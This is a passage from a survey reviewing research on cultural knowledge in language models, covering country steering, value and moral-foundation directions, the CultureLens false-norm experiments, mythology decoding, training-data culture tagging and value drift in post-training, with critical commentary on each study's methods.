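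In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of 22 countries a statement was about from the internal states of Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,334 statements, some from a collection of cultural facts from the web and the rest written by GPT-4.1. The researchers removed the names of countries, nationalities and places, so that "Canadian whisky" became "this whisky". The classifier still reached an F1 score of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. F1 combines how many of a country's statements the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that country. Scores were above 30% at every layer and generally rose towards the later ones.

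A perfect score was impossible, because a statement such as "tea is popular" fits many countries. But even a program that only counts words could link a statement about maple syrup to Canada, so part of the 53.2% may come from the vocabulary. A second classifier that sees only the words would show how much.

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, compared a model's internal states with the text it wrote. They had the post-trained Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. A classifier trained on the internal states identified the nationality 97% of the time, while one trained on the words did no better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two sets in sentence structure or in features such as hedging.

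They conclude that the model represents cultural differences in academic writing that do not show in the text as a whole. But the prompt stated the nationality, and attention carries information from the prompt into the states for every later word. A simpler explanation is that the classifier may have recovered the instruction and nothing about British or Chinese writing. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a classifier can also recover information that the model does not use.

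### Sparse features and steering towards a country

Researchers can test for influence by changing the internal states and checking whether the output changes, which is called steering. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Khanuja and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Each feature tends to have a clearer meaning than a neuron.

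They kept the features that carried the most information about which country a statement described, and averaged them over each country's statements to get a profile. To steer towards a country, they subtracted the average profile of all the other countries from its own, converted the result back into a direction *v* in the model's internal states, and added it while the model was writing:

h′ = h + αv,

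where *h* is the original state and α sets the strength.

In an invented example from the study, the features respond to rice, baseball, tea and breakfast. Breakfast comes up equally for all three countries, so it doesn't help distinguish them and drops out. The first three rows below are the profiles from the example, and the last row follows from the subtraction.

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
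| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Direction towards Japan | +4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

Steering towards Japan adds rice and removes baseball, as intended. It also removes tea, because the British statements mention tea more than the three Japanese statements do, even though one of those mentions green tea. The method emphasises what sets a country apart, which can differ from what is common there. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

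Many of the real features concern recognisable topics. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil, and a feature for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries. The features most typical of Russia concern sanctions and international relations, which probably reflects English-language news more than Russian life.

Khanuja and colleagues compared steering with telling the model "I am from [country]", using about two dozen prompts such as "Write me a recipe for a local dish". Two language models judged the results. They rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, and they disagreed or found no difference in the rest. Steered text also contained rarer cultural details. Combining the two methods worked even better, so the model apparently contained knowledge that the prompt alone did not bring out.

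The comparison probably favours steering somewhat, because for each country the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which steered text scored better than text from the ordinary prompt. Steered text won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness for Thailand, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11 when the prompt did not also name the country.

Countries that share a language are a harder test. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that keep the language fixed and vary the country, such as Morocco and Egypt in Arabic. Instead of averaging features, the researchers trained a steering direction on pairs of better and worse answers. When the questions named the country, this raised Gemma 2 2B's average multiple-choice accuracy for three Portuguese-speaking countries from 26% to 44%, though simply averaging internal states already reached 43%. For Morocco, accuracy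 rose only from 12.6% to 14.0%. Gemini generated the reference answers, which the team then filtered, so the test partly measures whether Gemma agrees with Gemini, a larger model also made by Google.

### Steering along the Inglehart–Welzel axes

Values are harder to recognise in a text than food and customs are. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move models' values along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They turned the map's ten questions into 600 scenarios with two options each. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. The probabilities the model assigns to the two options determine its position on the map.

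To find a direction for secular values, they ran each scenario through the model once with the secular option and once with the traditional one, and averaged the differences between the model's internal states. They found a direction for self-expression the same way. Then they steered three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

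Steering worked, but not along one axis at a time. Dang and colleagues measured this with the ratio

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|.

E would be 0 if the axes were independent. It averaged between 0.72 and 0.81, so steering a model one unit towards secular values typically also moved it about three quarters of a unit along the other axis. Combining steering with a description of the country brought models closer to the human positions than either did alone, and lowered E to 0.53 for Llama.

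The two axes are also coupled in human data, where countries' positions on them correlate at 0.474. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror a real connection between the values, which is plausible, since people who write in favour of abortion rights often also write in favour of gay rights. But the coupling looks stronger in the models than in the human data. If countries are equally spread on both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about half a unit higher on the other. The scenarios could also contribute. Gemini wrote the first drafts, and if it tended to make both the secular and the self-expressive options sound like personal freedom, that alone would make the two directions overlap.

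To check whether the scenarios measure the same thing as the survey questions, Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the questions and matching scenarios. The answers were significantly related on six of the ten topics. For the other four, it is unclear whether the two measure the same thing. Steering could also hurt performance. In the worst case, it lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 61% to 53%.

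The directions in this study contain no information about any country. Vietnam, for example, is only a target position on the map, so steering a model toward it may make the model's answers about God and authority more typical of Vietnam without adding any knowledge of the country. By contrast, Khanuja and colleagues add a country's typical topics but do not test whether the model's moral judgments change.

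### Moral concepts in the hidden layers

Schramowski and colleagues had scored phrases along a single moral direction from bad to good. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five directions, one for each category of moral concern in moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). For each foundation, they averaged the model's internal states over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about mere social conventions. They did this for seven models, each with and without post-training.

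Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models without post-training, each of the five directions separated the relevant posts from a comparison group, so these distinctions must come from pre-training. The paper calls the directions "highly separable", which overstates the result. Measured at whichever layer gave the clearest separation, the gap between the groups ranged from 0.16 standard deviations, where the two groups overlap almost completely, to 0.71.

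The directions existed before post-training, which changed them differently depending on the developer. It made care stand out more in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering the models along these directions changed their answers to a moral questionnaire in nearly every case, in proportion to the strength of the steering. It also shifted their answers about politics, in line with research linking loyalty, authority and sanctity to conservatism in people.

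Yu and colleagues take the five directions as support for moral foundations theory, which holds that human morality has several separate foundations, over a rival theory that it is all based on harm. But they supplied the five categories themselves. A newer version of moral foundations theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and if they had labelled the scenarios that way, they might well have found six directions.

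The study also does not establish whose morality the models have learned. Indonesians and Swedes can both recognise that a question concerns sanctity and still disagree about what violates it. A direction for sanctity shows that a model can identify the subject, and steering shows that researchers can change how much weight the model gives it, but neither shows which group's norms the model would apply.

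### The labels decide what counts as culture

All these methods start from texts that someone has already sorted into cultures or moral categories, and changing the texts changes what the methods find. Yamamoto and colleagues showed this by rerunning CULNIG on Gemma 3 12B with questions about etiquette instead of food, work and sport. They again found about 8,000 neurons, but only 1,347 were the same, so about five in six depended on which part of culture the questions covered. The overlap was still far larger than chance would produce, and switching off either set reduced scores on both kinds of question.

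Khanuja and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B. When they selected features using only the facts from the web, in which every statement names its country, 14% of the chosen features came from the first layer, where they probably just detect the country's name, such as "Canada". After they added GPT-4.1's statements without country names, the figure fell to 0.2%.

The studies also divide the world differently. Namazifard and Galke treat everything in English as one culture, while Khanuja and colleagues use separate labels for England, Scotland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and Ireland. Both found patterns inside the model that match their labels, but neither result shows which division is right. Khanuja and colleagues say their method would work with any other labels, such as regions, communities or language groups, given enough data. This makes it useful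 to someone who already knows which groups to compare, but finding a direction for Scotland is not evidence that Scotland has its own culture.

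## Whether a model uses the cultural knowledge it holds: the CultureLens experiments

When a model gives bad advice about Indonesia, it may never have learned the relevant Indonesian custom, or it may have learned the custom but based its answer on something else. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. A classifier that finds information about Indonesia in the model's internal states doesn't show this either, because the model may not use that information when it answers. The distinction matters because more training text about Indonesia would help mainly if the model had never learned the custom.

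A second question can sometimes show that a model holds cultural knowledge it didn't use in its first answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The seven models they tested usually answered at least 10 percentage points more questions correctly when the questions were in English and began with "I live in" and a country than when the same questions were in the local language and named no country. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of this gap. But when the prompt named a country, the stories the models wrote became more alike and more stereotyped.

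In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, four commercial models estimated the differences between 90 societies at less than half their measured size. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the information or the prompts failed to draw it out. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often identified a taboo correctly but then failed to act on that knowledge.

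*The Culture Within*, by Samee Arif and colleagues, introduced the CultureLens benchmark in October 2026. CultureLens combines both kinds of evidence. The team gave models true and false statements about a country's customs, then interfered with their internal processing to find out why the models followed the false statements.

### One custom under eight conditions

The customs come from Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that describes the cultures of migrant communities. According to Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture*, Indonesians do not open gifts immediately. Arif and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro extract such customs and turn them into 9,261 records covering 75 countries. The record for this one has these parts:

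- **Situation and question.** A guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. What should the host do with it?
- **Country.** The party takes place in Indonesia.
- **True norm.** People do not open gifts as soon as they receive them.
- **False norm.** People open gifts as soon as they receive them.

Every prompt included the situation and the question. Some versions included nothing else, while others added the country, the true norm or both, and one added the country and the false norm. For 3,495 records, further versions included a sentence about a relevant value, such as the importance of not offending others, bringing the total to eight conditions. *NormAd* (2024), an earlier benchmark, had already varied the context from abstract values to explicit norms.

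The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The models either chose between two options (set the gift aside or open it right away) or gave advice in their own words. Two other language models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom, without seeing which version of the prompt had produced it. They agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, followed by the percentage of free advice that matched the custom, for the main conditions:

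| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

When told only the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in 76% to 87% of cases but recommended it unprompted in only 58% to 75%. Part of this gap arises because the question can be answered reasonably without mentioning the custom. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, but not time with family, which is the custom in the profile. It would be harsh to call this reasonable advice a failure to use cultural knowledge. The team read 60 partly matching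 answers and found that 36 were accurate about the country but did not mention the custom.

The multiple-choice scores also overstate how much the models use cultural knowledge. With no country in the prompt, the models chose correctly in 70% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and naming the country added only 6 to 11 points. Many of the customs must follow from ordinary politeness, or the situations and options must contain hints.

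### Believing the wrong statement

The models were much more likely to follow a true norm when the prompt named the country. When the norm differed from what a model would have said anyway, the models followed it in 61% to 67% of cases without the country and 88% to 92% with it. These figures exclude five English-speaking countries. For example, when the prompt said that most people point at things with their chin, Gemma replied that this was a trick question and that people point with a finger. It accepted the custom when the prompt said that this was in Samoa.

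Naming the country made false norms more believable too. When the prompt gave a false norm without naming the country, Llama's advice still matched the real custom in 28% of cases. When the prompt also named the country, that figure fell to 18%. Gemma's fell from 26% to 17%, while Qwen's hardly changed. If the models had been checking the norm against what they knew about the country, naming the country should have raised these figures.

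In one example, Llama said that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but called it impolite after the prompt stated the opposite. Llama usually repeated the false norm as a fact about the country. In a small sample, Qwen more often attributed it to the prompt, with phrases such as "Based on the specific cultural context you provided". When asked about authority in an Egyptian household, Qwen described the usual custom and then explained that the prompt overrode it. Qwen may have read the false norm as a rule of the exercise rather than as a fact about Egypt.

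### A default close to the United States

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

To look for this default inside the models, Arif and colleagues recorded the internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. If *h*₀ is the state with no country named and *h*₁ the state with one, the size of the shift is

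shift = ‖h₁ − h₀‖ / ‖h₀‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. A shift of 0.4 means that naming the country moved the state by 40% of its original length. Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest average shift in all three models, at 0.52 to 0.73 times the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group. The state with no country named therefore lies closest to the state for the United States. Countries with larger shifts also gained more from being named, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

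A common name such as "United States" might shift the model's internal state less than a rare one, regardless of the model's default. The pattern also varies among English-speaking countries, since New Zealand had only the 31st smallest shift in Gemma. But the models' advice also leaned American, so an American default is the most natural explanation.

The models' picture of the United States may not be very accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports how four models rated everyday behaviour when the prompt named no society. Three of them gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the same ratings were compared with those of actual survey respondents, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies.

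### Predicting the answer before it begins

Arif and colleagues say that a model "resists" a false norm if its advice still matches the documented custom. They trained a classifier to predict resistance from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a case of resistance above a case of compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for a classifier that only counted the words in the prompt. The scores barely changed when the team included only customs that the model got right when given just the country, so the classifier was not simply detecting which customs the model knew.

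The team describes this as the model deciding before it answers. Random variation was off, so the prompt fully determined each answer and the answers had to be predictable in principle. The classifier still scored 0.75 to 0.84 when the prompt contained the false norm but no country. Whether a model resists therefore depends mostly on the statement itself, and much less on how the statement fits the country.

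A feature can also predict resistance without giving much control over it. In Qwen, one sparse autoencoder feature predicted resistance with a score of at least 0.83, but switching it on raised the resistance rate only from 46.2% to 49.5%.

### Cutting off the false norm

To find out how a false norm takes effect, the team stopped the model from reading it. The researchers left the norm in the prompt but set the attention from the answer to the norm's tokens to zero, either in every layer or in a few. These are the percentages of answers that resisted, over 400 records:

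| Treatment of the false norm | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| Blocked in every layer | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| Never stated | 58.8 | 68.0 |

The middle layers were 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 and 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48. Blocking the same number of later layers changed resistance by only about 2 points. Each layer has many attention heads, which read from other tokens in parallel. In Llama, blocking just eight of the 128 heads in the four middle layers had almost the full effect. In Gemma, the eight most important heads accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

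The most direct evidence on whether knowledge was missing or overridden comes from splitting the records by whether the model gave the right advice when told only the country. Where Llama had given the right advice, it resisted the false norm only 25.5% of the time, and blocking the norm in every layer raised this to 88.9%. For Gemma, the rate rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. Blocking it only in the middle layers raised the rates to 66.0% for Llama and 73.2% for Gemma. Where the models had given the wrong advice, blocking the norm in every layer brought the rates to only 13.9% for Llama and 25.8% for Gemma.

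Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers used norm erasure on it. They replaced the internal states at the norm's tokens with the average state of the text describing the situation, so later layers received no information about the norm from those tokens. On customs that Qwen knew, erasure before the middle layers raised resistance from 53.3% to 93.4%. Erasure after the middle layers had a much smaller effect, because the information had already moved to other tokens. In all three models, information about true norms moved at about the same depth as information about false ones.

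*The Culture Within* correctly concludes that the models keep their knowledge and the stated norm overrides it. Their recovery when the norm is blocked is less surprising than it sounds. A prompt cannot change a model's parameters, and blocking the norm leaves the model with almost the same information as a prompt that never stated it. The blocking experiments are more valuable for locating where the norm takes effect. Studies of culture neurons had shown where knowledge of customs might be stored, but not where a competing claim takes effect.

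Qwen distinguished true norms from false ones fairly well, and better than Llama and Gemma did. When a stated norm opposed the advice they would otherwise have given, all three models adopted it in about 85% of cases if it was true. If it was false, Llama and Gemma still adopted it in 74% to 77% of cases, while Qwen did so in only 49%.

### Changing the source of the claim

The team then kept the wording of the false norm and changed how the prompt introduced it. The table shows how often the models resisted:

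| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Stated first, with the country after it | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Plain statement, then "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Mentioning a guide eliminated Qwen's advantage. This matters in practice because many chatbots look up documents before answering, and a document comes with an apparent source. A wrong claim on a travel website could easily override correct knowledge the model already holds.

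In the last row, where the user expresses doubt, Qwen scores 91%, well above the 75% or so it manages from the country alone, so the doubt must do more than prompt the model to use its knowledge. If a user doubts that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the obvious alternative is that they wait, and the model could get this right by contradicting the claim, without knowing anything about Indonesia. Adding the same doubt to true norms would show how often this happens.

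### Training models to resist

Arif and colleagues next trained the models on reference answers written by DeepSeek. One version learned only from prompts that named the country. A second also learned from prompts with values, true norms and false norms, and its reference answers corrected the false norms before giving advice. The table shows how often each version's advice matched the documented custom:

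| Model and training | Country only | With true norm | With false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama, country prompts | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama, with corrections | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, no extra training | 63.9% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma, with corrections | 71.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 73.7% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
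| Qwen, with corrections | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

Training on country prompts alone improved the models' knowledge of customs and made them even easier to mislead. Adding corrections largely solved that problem but lowered scores by 5 to 6 points when the stated norm was true.

Training with corrections did more harm when someone in the situation asked for something unusual, such as a host who wants a guest to keep their shoes on. The considerate thing is to do as the person asks. Llama recommended this 75% of the time before training and 26% after training with corrections. Gemma fell from 84% to 36% and Qwen from 84% to 21%. The models had learned to favor the custom over the person's request. Adding examples of such requests to Llama's training raised its score to 100% and lowered its resistance to false norms by only about 3 points when the prompt named the country. However, the test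 requests had much the same form as the training ones, and resistance dropped from 80% to 67% when the prompt didn't name a country.

The corrected models resisted false norms just as well on eight countries left out of training. The team infers that they learned a general way of handling stated norms, not facts about particular countries. But the corrected Llama still followed 80% of true norms and resisted 80% of false ones when the team removed the country from the prompt. Whether people open gifts immediately, for example, depends on the country, so the model must often have relied on other clues, perhaps details of the situation or something about how DeepSeek phrases a reversed custom. These clues could also explain the results on unseen countries, where they would work equally well, but they might be missing when a real user makes an honest mistake.

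### Recognising a god and naming one

A study from August 2026 places the failure at a different point. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models, with up to 34 billion parameters, on mythology. They took 27 roles, such as sun god or thief of fire, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. The tasks became progressively harder:

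| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A classifier reads the internal states for a named figure and picks the tradition | 79% |
| The model picks the right figure from ten names | 67% |
| The model produces the name itself | 26% |

The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the states of intermediate layers directly into words, and found that the correct name began to appear only in the last 12% of layers. They then swapped internal states between prompts about different traditions. The swaps changed which tradition's name the model preferred mainly when made in the last quarter of the network, although the classifier could often identify the tradition from much earlier layers. They conclude that the models represent the cultures well but fail to turn that representation into output.

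The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the classifier is given the name, while the model has to produce it. Many people can recognise Ilmarinen as Finnish but couldn't name the smith of Finnish mythology, and a model may likewise recognise a name without being able to recall it. Spelling also helps the classifier, since one that saw only the letters of the names reached 60%. The late layers turn internal states into words on any subject, so an effect on the output in those layers may have little to do with culture.

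The free answers show little sign of one dominant substitute, although Chelombitko and colleagues also describe the output as collapsing onto dominant traditions. When a model got a figure wrong under all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than defaulting to a dominant figure such as Zeus. The multiple-choice test gives their description more support, since in 49% of errors on Roman figures the model chose the Greek counterpart.

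Some of the errors counted against models may also be mistakes in the answer key. The key lists Apollo as the Greek sun god and Baldr as the Norse one, so a model that answered Helios or Sól would apparently get no credit.

Still, some of the missing names are clearly in the models. When questions were asked in both English and a language associated with the tradition, and a correct answer in either counted, the models produced 36% more names than with the better of the two languages alone. English worked much better for Greek and Egyptian figures, while Finnish and Chinese worked slightly better for figures from their own traditions.

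The two studies' findings about where culture matters in a network are compatible because they examine different processes. CultureLens traces how a false sentence in the prompt comes to influence the answer, which happens in the middle layers, while the mythology study traces how the model produces a name as output.

### Customs collected for Australians

The "true" norms in CultureLens are true according to Cultural Atlas, a website designed for an Australian audience. The site aims to describe what a first-generation migrant is likely to be familiar with, and warns readers not to form expectations of individuals from its profiles. Its researchers interview community members who mostly live in Australia, and choose countries by the size of each country's migrant population there. As a result, CultureLens covers Samoa, Tonga and Malta but not Nigeria.

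The profiles are more detailed than the records made from them. Just below the line about not opening gifts, the Indonesian page gives separate advice for Muslim, Chinese and Hindu Indonesians, including that Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before accepting it. The birthday record mentions only Indonesia. It is also what anthropologists call a thin description, because it gives the behaviour but not what it means to the people involved. The human annotators checked whether each scenario matched the documented norm, not whether people in the country would agree with it.

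All the prompts were in English, and the three models are mid-sized, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Larger commercial models, whose internal states outsiders cannot examine, may resist false norms more often.

### When a model should accept a correction

CultureLens counts a model as failing whenever it gives up the documented custom. Outside the benchmark, giving way will often be sensible. A user in Surabaya who says that her family opens presents at once knows more about the party than the model does. And when the three models were given only the country, their advice matched the profiles just 58% to 75% of the time. *The Culture Within* acknowledges that a model trained not to give way could dismiss someone describing a real custom of their own community.

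Whether resistance is worth having depends on how often people are wrong. Let *q* be the share of stated norms that are false. Using the figures for Llama, the percentage of advice that matches the custom is

before training: 93.3(1 − q) + 17.3q

after training with corrections: 86.9(1 − q) + 85.4q

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.07 for Gemma and 0.09 for Qwen. If fewer than about 7% of the customs that users mention are false, all three models give better advice without the corrections, even before counting the requests they would wrongly refuse with them. The share may well be that low when people describe their own weddings and dinners, but it may be higher on web pages about other people's customs.

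## Which cultures reach the training data, and what later training does to values

A false statement in a prompt can override what a model has learned about a custom, but only if the model learned the custom at all. A group's values may be missing from a model's answers because the pre-training text contained too little about them, because post-training removed them, or because the model learned them but doesn't express them. Some researchers have looked for the explanation in the training data, and others have tested models repeatedly during post-training.

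### Tagging text for culture

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, audited public training data for Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They had Cohere's Command A model tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets, and released the result as a dataset called CultureMarkers. The tags give each item's subject, task, place and type of cultural content, and a separate program identified the language. There are five types of cultural content:

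- knowledge, such as which public practices are unusual in the Netherlands
- preference, meaning shared moral, social or political attitudes
- dynamics, or how people behave in a situation, such as what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt
- bias, meaning stereotypes and discrimination
- general culture, for any other cultural reference

The last type is very broad. The instructions to Command A count both adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees and translating a book passage from Russian to Korean as cultural. As a result, 95% of translation requests got a cultural tag. Those tagged requests make up about 28% of all cultural items in the three main post-training datasets and a collection of chatbot conversations.

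| Dataset | What it is for | Tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training on web pages | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Post-training on example answers | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Post-training on better and worse answers | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Post-training on reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Example answers from an international community | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

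UltraFeedback has a higher share of cultural content than Dolci, which comes before it in training, so the overall share does not decline steadily through the stages as Sahu and colleagues describe. Within most subjects, UltraFeedback's share is lower, which fits their description, but 42% of the Dolci items are mathematics, which lowers Dolci's overall share. Post-training data can also be as rich in culture as web pages when people deliberately make it so, as with Aya.

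The drop from 65% to 12% is probably exaggerated, because Command A read the whole text of pre-training data but only the user's prompt in post-training data. A long web page is much more likely to mention something cultural, such as a festival, than a one-line question is. The change of subject explains only part of the drop, since Dolci's cultural share would rise only to about 26% if it covered the same mix of subjects as CulturaX. Even within the humanities and arts, the share is 88% in CulturaX and 49% in Dolci, though some of that gap could also come from reading only the prompts.

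### Which places the text is about

Sahu and colleagues conclude that cultural diversity narrows in post-training, but their evidence is mostly about the amount of cultural content. They found Dolci more geographically diverse than CulturaX. The 50 most common places in CulturaX's cultural text include only one country each from Africa, South America and North America. India is the most common place in both datasets.

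The sampling partly explains this ranking. The team took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 in each other language. Spain and most of Latin America therefore shared 10,000 Spanish documents, while many Indian languages could each contribute 10,000. The 65% figure also describes this sample, not CulturaX as a developer would use it.

The results within each language are more informative. The table shows the most common places in CulturaX's cultural text, as a share of the items that have a place:

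| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt, 19% | Saudi Arabia, 11% | Morocco, 6% |
| English | United States, 18% | India, 8% | United Kingdom, 4% |
| German | Germany, 63% | Austria, 9% | Switzerland, 6% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74% | Portugal, 11% | United States, 1% |
| Spanish | Spain, 32% | Mexico, 13% | Argentina, 13% |

German is a better proxy for Germany than Arabic is for Egypt. Mexico has far more people than Spain, but its share of the Spanish text is less than half of Spain's. Texts are tagged by the place they are about, not where their writers live, so an American's account of a holiday in India counts as Indian. Adding languages brought in more places, but beyond a certain point it did not raise the cultural share.

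### The tags rest on a proxy too

Three native speakers per language checked a sample of the tags in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The annotators' agreement with one another on the type of culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement about places was much higher, above 0.7 in every language except Korean.

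People usually agreed on which country a prompt was about, but much less often on whether and how it was cultural. Sahu and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the ambiguity of culture, but it also means that the 65% and the 12% depend on a judgment that native speakers make quite differently. All the checked prompts came from Aya, so the check provides little evidence of how well the tags work on web pages.

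In a summary of their audit, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), the Cohere Labs team write that they do not treat language or geography as substitutes for culture. They use another proxy. Their categories come from a classification of existing culture benchmarks, and many of the examples they gave Command A, the model that does the tagging, come from such benchmarks, so an item counts as cultural if it resembles what researchers already test. If someone asks whether to move out of their parents' house, without naming a country, Command A could easily tag the question as having no culture, even though the answer may be full of values.

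### What training with the tags changed

Sahu and colleagues then tested whether the tags could improve Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters. They first trained the finished version further on only the cultural part of a multilingual version of Dolci. This raised its score by only 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour is acceptable in a given country, and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points.

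Their second method worked better. They took the version without post-training and trained it on all the data, with tags added to the prompts and answers, so the model learned to write tags before answering. Compared with the same training without tags, this raised the NormAd score by 8.0 points and the score on a test of social bias by 6.0, but lowered the score on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, by 1.0.

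The gain on NormAd depended on how the model answered:

| NormAd accuracy | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct answer | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| English, reasoning first | 70.6% | 66.9% |
| Several languages, direct answer | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Several languages, reasoning first | 68.6% | 64.7% |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, the tags made it worse. This may be because writing a tag, such as a country's name, works as a brief reasoning step, which helps a model that would otherwise answer immediately. The team ran each evaluation only once, so small differences, such as the one on BLEnD, may be noise. The experiment still shows that tags can help a model use its data. It does not test whether the fall in cultural content during post-training makes models forget anything, and Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much models forget.

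### When a model's stances move

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models at many points during post-training to track how their values changed. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", based on prompts from people in 75 countries. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the averages of these three probabilities over its answers on that topic.

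They used two measures of change. If *p* is the average probability of one stance, then

drift magnitude = *p* at the end of a stage − *p* at the start

drift time = steps until *p* gets close to its highest or lowest point / all steps in the stage.

A drift time of 0.09 therefore means that the stance had practically reached its extreme after 9% of the training.

The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The two sets of examples were WildChat, which consists of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca, which a language model generated. Both taught the models values, although neither was meant to. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised its probability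 of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left its probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged. These shifts match the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Next came preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods:

- PPO trains a second model to score answers, and then rewards high scores while penalising large departures from the starting model.
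- DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model.
- SimPO does much the same without the starting model, and largely stops once the better answer is ahead by a set margin.

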